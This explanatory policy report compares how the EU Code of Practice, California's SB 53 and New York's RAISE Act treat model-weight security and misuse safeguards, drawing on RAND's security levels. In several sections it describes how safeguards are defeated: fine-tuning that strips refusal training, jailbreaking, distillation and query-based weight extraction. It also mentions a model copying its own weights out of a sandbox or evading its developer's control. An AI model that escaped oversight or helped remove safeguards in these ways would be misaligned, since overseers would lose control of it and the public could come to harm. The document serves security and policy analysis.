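# Model-weight security and misuse safeguards in the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

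## Why does model-weight security matter to misuse safeguards?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model has many billions of them, and they hold nearly everything the model can do, so whoever has a copy can run the model and alter it. The measures a company takes to prevent theft of its model's weights are called weight security. People may also get dangerous help from a model without stealing its weights, just by asking it for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, for example. The measures that keep them from getting such help are called misuse safeguards.

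Three sets of rules now ask developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, for both model-weight security and misuse safeguards. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary; independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a binding state law that took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which was amended in 2026, is also binding but only takes effect on 1 January 2027.

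### What a thief gets

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of mathematical operations, and weights, which are the numbers those operations use. When a user types a question, a program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them into numbers, multiplies those numbers by the weights in many successive layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training is the long process of adjusting the weights until these predictions are good.

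Nearly all of the expense of an AI model is in training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These models and prices are old, but the gap makes weights worth stealing because a thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. According to RAND, the only other thing a thief would need is the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal.

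A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes a theft easier to notice, but they can still be copied like any other file. By 2024, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their day had leaked permanently.

### Safeguards outside the weights and inside them

Most frontier developers keep their weights on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface, or API. When a customer sends a request, the server checks the account, and a filter, often a smaller AI model, may read the request and block it. If the request passes, the large model computes an answer, and another filter may read that answer before it goes out. Staff or software can search the traffic logs for patterns of abuse and ban the accounts behind them. Some developers also reserve their riskier functions for vetted customers. The customer gets text back, and the weights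 stay on the server.

Everything in that description is outside the weights and consists of separate programs and people between the user and the model. Refusal training, by contrast, changes the weights themselves. The developer trains the model on examples in which it declines dangerous requests, so it tends to decline them wherever it runs.

Stealing a model's weights defeats the safeguards outside the model, because the thief can run the copy on other hardware, where there is no filter or log and no account to ban. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), a paper on making models harder to retrain for harm, likewise states that filter models remain useful for a deployed service but cannot prevent changes to the weights. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, observed that developers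 also lose the ability to monitor use when they publish a model's weights.

A stolen model keeps its refusal training, but further training can undo it. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training for a short while on new examples. According to *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, which draws on experiments from 2023 and 2024, models can lose their safety training after malicious fine-tuning and even after benign fine-tuning. The benign case is probably more worrying for developers, because it means that whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards without trying to.

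Stealing a model's weights weakens its safeguards but does not entirely defeat them, because removing them by fine-tuning takes some skill, data and hardware. Researchers are also working on safeguards that would survive fine-tuning, such as training methods that make refusals harder to remove, and filtered pretraining, in which the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Filtering looks sturdiest in principle, because a thief cannot unlock knowledge the model does not have. The thief can still try to teach the model that material, and whether a developer can prevent this is a research question. Ordinary refusal training offers much less protection after a theft, because it depends on the thief not bothering to remove it.

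### What follows for any claim about safeguards

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards withstand some particular attacker. Let *t* be the chance that this attacker obtains the weights, and *m* the chance that the attacker gets past the safeguards on the hosted model without them. If holding the weights always yields the dangerous help, the attacker's overall chance of success is

*t* + (1 − *t*) × *m*.

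If safeguards fail 1% of the time and the chance of theft is 10% (both numbers are invented), the attacker succeeds 10.9% of the time. Making the safeguards ten times better lowers that only to about 10.1%, while halving the chance of theft lowers it to just under 6%. The formula slightly overstates the risk, since some thieves will lack the hardware to run a very large model, and some models will lack the knowledge the thief wants. But the attacker's chance of success can never fall much below the chance of theft unless protections built into the weights still work after they are stolen. So a claim that safeguards withstand a given attacker holds only if that attacker cannot obtain the weights.

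"Obtain" covers more than stealing. A lone novice cannot break into a frontier developer's data centre, but he can download weights that somebody else stole and posted. His chance of getting them therefore depends on the skill of the most capable thief who is willing to share. A spy agency would probably keep its copy to itself, but a disgruntled employee or an extortion gang might share theirs.

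Weight security also depends on misuse safeguards, because attackers can use the API to get at the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites work showing that an attacker can recover approximate weights, or information about the architecture, by querying a model over time. A cruder method is distillation, in which the attacker trains a new model on the old one's answers. The DeepMind paper suggests that refusals might keep dangerous capabilities from transferring to the new model. But according to later work cited in the 2026 unlearning paper, even answers from a model with its safeguards on may help an attacker draw harmful capabilities out of another model.

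For this reason, some controls both limit misuse and protect the weights. RAND recommends that developers who want protection against serious criminals cap the number of queries per set of credentials and block potentially malicious queries. It is hard to know how much these controls help protect the weights, because most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

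### Which attacker?

All of this depends on who the attacker is. An adversary class is a group of attackers with roughly the same skill, money, time and access. Access can make up for a lack of the other three. A disgruntled staff researcher with no hacking skill may be more dangerous than a gifted outsider.

The best-known set of classes comes from the 2024 RAND report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. The report defines five classes of attacker and a matching security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. The table condenses the definitions as reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

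| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and skill | Time and budget | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Days, up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable security professional | Weeks, up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no foothold in the organisation |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access |
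| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level groups | 100 people from several professions | A year, up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access from decades of work |

The steps between security levels are uneven. From SL2 to SL3, the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold and insiders are included for the first time. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, so a developer that has taken every measure listed for that level still has a large gap in its defences. The assurance also weakens at the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but one could only plausibly claim that an SL5 system stops most of them.

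To build the levels, the RAND team listed 38 ways to steal weights, from phishing and bribery to armed break-in, and had experts score how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. Broadly, a defence first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, encrypting one copy of the weights well does not protect a second copy on a poorly guarded machine.

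The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but did not agree at all about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer's claim to have reached SL4 is therefore much harder to judge than a claim to have reached SL2.

RAND presents its security levels as a guide for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The levels cover only theft, because RAND left the misuse of legitimate APIs out of its scope. A company could therefore protect its weights at SL3, against ten professionals with a million dollars, and still run filters that an amateur could get around just by talking to the model. The EU Code describes attackers in its own words.

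### The scale since 2024

People began to use the levels for policy almost at once. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed security duties that would tighten as models grow more capable, and pointed to RAND's scale as an example of how to codify them. He also wrote that no company met SL3, but that claim is now two years old and doesn't show where companies stand today. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which RAND's benchmark rules out from SL2 upwards.

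Most work since then has focused on the top of the scale. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, has since called for a national effort to reach it. His *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If he is right, the classes in the table will shift, and a lone professional with a good model may soon be able to do what used to take a team.

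The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, formed in March 2025 to make SL5 reachable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out a year later. It would keep the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection, and would physically limit how much data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who had beaten every other defence still could not carry the weights out. The acknowledgements include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. The draft leaves some large questions open, including whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government involvement.

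In RAND's extension of the scale, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and add a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind a model. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 on weights and ISL2 on insights. An unqualified "SL4" is now slightly ambiguous, though in most documents it still refers to weights.

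SL5 remains a goal. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked what AI security most needs. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first, and tamper-resistant hardware modules for weights, which somebody still has to design and build, came eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, as the paper discloses. More money may not solve another problem, which is that the Task Force's closed network serves development, training and internal use, while a model that answers the public has to be reachable from the internet. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf tools and standard industry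 practice.

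## What does the EU Code of Practice require for weight security and for misuse?

The Code of Practice is based on Article 55 of the AI Act, which gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. (A provider is the company that places a model on the EU market.) They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). The European Commission says this threshold is under review.

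The Act does not specify what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity. Its recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no duties of their own, clarify this only a little. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, cybersecurity must be adequate whether a provider offers the model on its own or inside a product. Under *Recital 115*, it should take into account accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. EU lawmakers therefore treated circumventing safeguards as a cybersecurity concern, alongside model theft.

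The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, covers weight security and misuse in separate commitments. Commitment 6 ("security mitigations") deals with unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft. Commitment 5 ("safety mitigations") covers misuse safeguards and their circumvention, along with measures against models that misbehave on their own. Commitment 6 is far more specific, with an appendix of 25 objectives, each paired with named controls, while Commitment 5 consists of one general standard and eight optional examples. This is probably because companies have decades of experience in keeping intruders out of networks and only a few years of experience in keeping chatbots from helping with weapons.

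### What signing gains a provider

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* (2025) that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code.

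Signing the Code doesn't make a provider immune from enforcement. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force in July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. A recital in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026) describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would oblige a regulator to treat a company that follows a standard as compliant with the law until somebody showed otherwise. Without it, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, could in principle accept that a signatory followed the Code and still find its protection inadequate under Article 55.

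A provider that does not sign the Code must prove compliance with the Act by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission expects the provider to explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's measures. The provider may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

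By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show its compliance on transparency and copyright separately. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. In April the Commission had listed 28 signatories, but none of the eight that have since dropped off is a major developer.

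Most of the companies on the list probably don't need the Safety and Security chapter. Its chairs wrote that they drafted it assuming only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, and warned that the 10^25 threshold might capture hundreds of models within a few years.

The European Commission said that the AI Office would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation straight after signing as a broken commitment, and gave the cybersecurity measures under Commitment 6 as an example. That was fair in July 2025, when the Code was new, but it is harder to justify incomplete implementation now that the Commission can enforce the Act. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

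### From a risk to a decision

Every signatory of the chapter first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that describes how it will assess and reduce risk. The signatory then puts each model through a four-step process at least once before the model goes on the market. Between full rounds of this process, it runs lighter, often automated tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

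The process begins with identifying the risks. The European Commission specifies four that no signatory may leave out:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

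The developer must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. Loss of control mostly concerns the model's own behaviour, and the other three are largely about misuse.

Theft of the weights appears in another appendix rather than on the list. It is among the possible sources of systemic risk, directly after "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". This placement is sensible because stolen weights are dangerous for what somebody could do with them. A developer that writes a scenario for a biological attack ought therefore to consider both an attacker who tricks the hosted model and one who runs a stolen copy. The Code requires scenarios for each risk but leaves their number and detail to the developer.

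The developer then analyses the risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how probable and how severe it would be. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". Testers should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which some developers call the helpful-only version. This version shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, and it is roughly what a thief would have after some fine-tuning. The developer must also test the safeguards against fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (wording requests so that the model complies when it should refuse). The more its case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard.

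Under Commitment 4, the developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. A developer might set one tier at the ability to help a biology student make a known pathogen, and the next at the ability to help an expert design a new one. The developer's Framework must describe the protections it would need at each tier.

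The Code does not state how much risk is acceptable. Each developer writes and justifies its own criteria, then applies them to its own model. This is defensible because nobody has a settled way to calculate the chance that a chatbot contributes to an epidemic, and a fixed number might have been arbitrary. But it lets the company that stands to profit from a release decide whether the risk is acceptable, and two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models while both complying with the Code.

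The Code does require a safety margin. The developer has to leave room for three kinds of error: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have understated its capabilities, and the safety or security mitigations may fail, including because somebody might circumvent, deactivate or subvert them. The margin therefore has to account for both the chance of theft and the chance of a jailbreak, as used in the previous section's formula. The Code does not specify the margin's size or ask the developer to combine the two chances into one estimate.

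If the risks are acceptable, the developer may proceed. If they are not, or soon won't be, the developer must take measures before continuing to develop, sell or use the model. It may have to hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it from sale. The developer adds safety mitigations, security mitigations or both, and repeats the process from risk identification.

Suppose tests find that a new model can help a biology student make a known pathogen. The developer trains the model to refuse and adds filters, and testers can no longer get the dangerous help through the API. In the second round, the developer has to assess whether the risk is now acceptable, which depends on who could take the weights and run the model without the filters. If security is weak, the developer should spend its effort on Commitment 6.

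The phrase "safety mitigations, security mitigations or both" lets the developer choose what to add in a given round, but Commitments 5 and 6 each apply regardless of that choice. A model is exempt from Commitment 6 only if it is weaker than a model whose weights are already public.

The Code lets a developer skip some requirements, including independent outside evaluation, if it can show that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The comparison covers benchmark scores, capabilities, tendencies and safety mitigations, but not security mitigations. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown. Unless weaker security counts as such grounds, a developer that guards the new weights less carefully than the old ones might still qualify.

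### Commitment 5: safeguards against misuse

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The chapter is less clear about safeguards against misuse. Commitment 5 has a single measure, 5.1, which requires safety mitigations to be appropriate, including "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The European Commission gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples. Under the chapter's glossary, whatever follows "including" is a minimum, so robustness is compulsory. How much robustness is sufficient depends on the developer's own decision under Commitment 4.

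Measure 5.1 mentions fine-tuning attacks, which a thief could also carry out, so a strict reading might require safeguards that survive theft of the weights. But the developer must also take into account the model's "release and distribution strategy". A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can argue that it only needs to address attacks through the fine-tuning it sells to customers, and that theft falls under Commitment 6. A company that publishes its weights can't argue this, since anyone can fine-tune the model. For a hosted model, the text seems to support either reading, and the narrower one is much easier to satisfy.

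The Code then lists eight examples of safeguards that developers can choose from. Several appeared in the previous section: filtering what goes into the model and what comes out, training the model to refuse or to give unhelpful answers, and limiting access to vetted users or widening it gradually. Others are broader or more speculative. A developer might offer tools that help other companies reduce the risk, or use techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour. For AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, the Code suggests model identification, special communication protocols and tools to monitor incidents. The last example covers emerging methods, such as ways to make a model's written reasoning easier to inspect.

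The Code also lists filtering the training data as an option, and this is the safeguard most likely to still work if the weights are stolen. But its example is data that might teach a model to misreport its own reasoning, and it doesn't mention data on pathogens or weapons. The Code allows a developer to filter out that material, or to leave it in and rely on filters at the API.

The Code also suggests staging access by not making the weights public at first. It therefore counts withholding the weights as a safety mitigation, although this works only if nobody steals them.

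No single example is mandatory, but the chapter sets a general expectation that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. The glossary defines this as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what most providers already do. The standard could become demanding in time, because if one developer showed that it could make refusals that fine-tuning doesn't remove, the AI Office would have grounds to ask the others why they hadn't done the same. For now, the standard's force depends on how willing the AI Office is to question developers' choices.

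### Commitment 6: security for the weights

Commitment 6 applies from a model's development until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Each signatory sets a Security Goal, specifying which attackers it intends to stop, and then implements the five groups of controls in Appendix 4.

The general controls in Appendix 4.1 are standard for any careful company. They include multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, email filters against phishing, rules on removable media such as USB sticks, and regular software updates. Guest networks have to be separate from the work network. The company should also adopt a "zero trust" architecture, in which a computer inside the network needs authorization for each resource, just as one outside it would.

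Appendix 4.2 covers the weights themselves, which it calls "unreleased model parameters." This term must include the weights of models that customers already use through an API, because Commitment 6 applies until the developer publishes or deletes the weights. The developer keeps a secure registry of every device and location that holds a copy. It controls access to those devices and sets alerts for attempts to copy weights to a device it doesn't manage, such as a researcher's own laptop. It encrypts the weights when it moves them and, as appropriate, when it stores them, with at least 256-bit security. It keeps the encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to prevent ordinary software from reading them.

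A model can't run while its weights are encrypted. Under the Code, the developer should therefore decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into memory that doesn't persist, so that no readable copy remains on a disk. The developer should also use confidential computing as appropriate. In confidential computing, the processor sets aside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read, and produces a cryptographic proof of which software is running there. The owner can withhold the decryption key until that proof has been verified. If the hardware works as designed, an intruder who has taken over the rest of the server still can't read the weights. Appendix 4.2 also restricts physical access to data centres to the staff who need it, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices.

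Appendix 4.3 covers the interfaces through which people and programs reach the weights. The developer authorises only the software and staff that need access, and checks those permissions at least every six months. A security team or an automated tool reviews each interface's code for weaknesses. The developer also hardens the interfaces, for example by limiting the rate at which data can leave, which slows any attempt to copy the weights. As few people as possible should be able to bypass these limits. Rate limits can also curb misuse, but the Code lists them only as a security measure.

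Appendix 4.4 covers insider threats. Developers have to run background checks on employees and contractors who have or might get access to the weights, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The appendix also treats the model itself as a possible insider, because a capable model that can run code might copy its own weights to another computer. Developers must therefore run models in sandboxes, which are closed environments such as virtual machines. They must also check training data for tampering, since someone who can alter the data might sabotage the model without stealing anything.

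Appendix 4.5 covers checking whether these security measures work. It calls for frequent red-teaming, in which hired attackers try to break in, and for bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws in public-facing systems. It also calls for developers to test the integrity of their personnel periodically, give outsiders a secure way to report problems, install software that detects suspicious activity, and keep a team to respond to the alerts.

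Appendix 4.5 also includes independent outside reviews of security, but their objective is outside validation "if internal expertise is inadequate". A developer that trusts its own security team could therefore conclude that it needs no outside review. For misuse, by contrast, independent evaluators must test the model unless it qualifies as similarly safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. One argument for the difference is that every outsider who learns how the weights are protected could leak that information. Still, staff who built a system are not the best judges of whether they are competent to check it, and relying on their judgment is probably the weakest point in an otherwise detailed appendix.

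The appendix covers weights much better than other assets worth stealing. Recital 115 also mentions algorithms and data sets, which the general controls protect to some extent. But no control is specific to the "algorithmic insights" that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade separately from weights.

### How a developer can substitute or delay controls

Each entry in Appendix 4 has two parts, an objective and a control marked "(a)". A developer may replace the control with another that achieves the same objective, for example because the listed control doesn't suit its organisation or equipment. A developer whose chips don't support confidential computing could run the model on isolated machines with very few administrators and close monitoring, and argue that this prevents unauthorised access to the weights during use. It would need a good argument, because an administrator of those machines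 could still read the weights.

This flexibility is sensible for a document written in the expectation that security methods would change. But it makes compliance harder to check, because the AI Office has to judge whether a substitute works instead of checking measures against a list. Some entries leave room for judgment even without a substitute, since confidential computing and red-teaming apply only "as appropriate".

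A developer may also phase in security controls as the model grows more capable. Early in training, a model can do very little, so there is no strong reason to guard it like a finished one, and building the most expensive protections first would delay training for little benefit. But capability can rise quickly, and a developer can't recall weights once someone has copied them. Phasing in controls is safe only if the developer tests often enough during training to anticipate a jump in capability and has the next controls ready before it happens. The lighter tests between full assessments are meant to provide this warning, and the developer chooses when to run them.

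METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template Framework based mainly on the chapter. Like the Code, the template puts safety mitigations and security mitigations under separate headings, and it follows them with a section on how effective the mitigations are. This gives a developer an obvious place to explain how theft of the weights would affect its misuse safeguards, but the developer could also fill in the two mitigation sections without connecting them.

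### What the Model Report has to contain

Under Measure 7.2, a signatory must justify in detail, in its Model Report to the AI Office, why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and describe how it decided to go ahead. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For a developer that relies on filters at the API, theft of the weights is an obvious example. If one of the stated conditions occurs, the developer must update the report.

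Measure 7.3 requires the evidence. The table lists what the European Commission requires for weight security and for misuse, including the external reports under Measure 7.4.

| | Misuse safeguards and other safety mitigations | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Description | All safety mitigations in place | The Security Goal and all security mitigations in place |
| Justification | How they meet Measure 5.1 | How they meet the Security Goal, and how far they match standards or guidance such as RAND's report on securing weights |
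| Weak points | Their limitations | Reasons for any substitute control |
| Outside evidence | Available reports from independent evaluators | Available reports from independent security reviews |

As the third row shows, a developer has to describe the limitations of its misuse safeguards, but for security it only has to justify its departures from the controls listed in Appendix 4. If a developer adopted every control but still doubted that they would stop the attackers in its Security Goal, that doubt would appear only in its explanation of how the goal is met or in its account of the safety margin.

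Measure 7.3 also requires the developer to compare the risks with its safety and security mitigations in place against the risks from the "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose testers have drawn out as much of its capability as they can. The difference shows how much the claim of acceptable risk depends on the mitigations. If a model is acceptable with them but would be very dangerous without them, the AI Office can see that theft of its weights would matter a great deal and can ask whether the Security Goal is high enough. The Code doesn't require the developer to answer that question unprompted. The comparison also combines the two kinds of mitigation, so a reader may not be able to tell which kind reduces the risk.

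The report must also describe, at a high level, how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months and which new safety or security mitigations it intends to add for later versions. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail throughout the report.

A developer should give the AI Office the full report by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security law requires. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version immediately. The interim version must include the reasons for proceeding and any important changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the descriptions of the safeguards and security controls. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learns in detail what protects it. For its most capable models, a developer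 normally has to update the report at least every six months. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary leaves out anything that would help an attacker or reveal commercial secrets.

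## What do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The laws leave most of the plan's content to the developer and, unlike Appendix 4 of the EU Code, do not list specific controls for protecting model weights.

New York copied most of the RAISE Act from California's SB 53, so the two texts are similar. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, contains SB 53 as enacted. New York's rewritten text is in bill S8828, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed on 8 January 2026 and which replaces the version the legislature passed in 2025.

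### Which developers the laws cover

Both laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then used another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed 10^26.

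Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Smaller developers must publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither law therefore requires smaller developers to publish anything about how they guard their models' weights.

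While SB 53 was in the legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to its revenue test. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, and gave DeepSeek as an example. They also quoted a warning against such tests from the expert group that Governor Newsom had asked to study the subject. These groups wanted a lighter law in most other respects, but they were right about the revenue test. A start-up with rich investors and no product could train a frontier model with almost no revenue, and its weights would be just as dangerous if stolen.

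From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions, including the thresholds, each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at accredited universities and the state-backed Empire AI consortium.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

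The two laws define catastrophic risk in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
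- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The laws exclude risks from information already available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from combining a model with other software when the model contributed little to the harm. They also don't count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

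Because the definition includes "storage", it seems wide enough to cover the theft and later misuse of model weights. If a developer stores its weights carelessly and a thief uses them to get help with a biological weapon, the careless storage has arguably contributed to the resulting deaths. The developer could still dispute whether it should have foreseen that particular theft.

The definition may also spread beyond the two states. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill dated July 2026, repeats much of it, including the exclusions.

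### The ten matters in a framework

The plan that a large developer has to publish is called a frontier AI framework. It must address ten matters:

1. bringing national, international and industry standards into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments;
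4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, including deciding when a changed model needs a new report;
7. cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company;
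8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance to make sure that the company follows these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

Both laws treat misuse safeguards as mitigations and cover weight security in a separate entry, with nothing connecting the two. A developer must base its mitigations on its capability assessments, so it must at least explain how it responds when a model becomes more dangerous. The entry on weight security has no such condition, so a developer could describe the same security for a model that can help make a pathogen as for one that can't.

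The review before deployment has the same gap. A developer that adds filters to a dangerous model must explain how it reviews their adequacy, but neither law clearly requires it to consider whether someone could steal the weights and run the model without the filters. The EU Code, by contrast, requires a safety margin that allows for both theft and failed filters.

Both laws list weight security separately from risk mitigation, which suggests that lawmakers thought of it as a separate subject, and a developer can do the same without breaking any rule. A developer could also treat weight security as one of its mitigations, since it reduces catastrophic risk and the laws define the whole framework as a set of protocols for managing that risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, also lists protection of weights separately from risk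 mitigation.

### Why the duties set no minimum

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. If a company's framework says that only 40 employees can access the weights but 400 can, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The duty is only as demanding as the framework, so a company that never promised a limit on access doesn't violate it by giving access to 400 employees.

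The developer may also weaken its promises later, because neither law requires a new version of the framework to be as protective as the old one. It must review the framework at least once a year, and it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. The duty to keep these promises also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a precise promise is easier to break.

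Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

This ban may offer the best legal argument for connecting the two protections. Suppose a company claims that terrorists can't get help with biological weapons from its model, but its own security team has warned that the weights are easy to steal. An attorney general could argue that the claim is misleading because it holds only for people who don't have the weights. The company might answer that it was describing its hosted service. It could also avoid the problem by admitting that its security is weak, since the ban applies only to dishonesty.

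The third duty is to publish a transparency report, which a frontier developer must do before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and other steps they took to fulfil the framework. A developer can include all this in the system card it already publishes with a model.

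The transparency report would cover weight security only among those "other steps", if at all. It is also poorly timed for this, since thieves can take a model's weights long before its release. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the summary doesn't have to cover theft either.

Developers may redact only what they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

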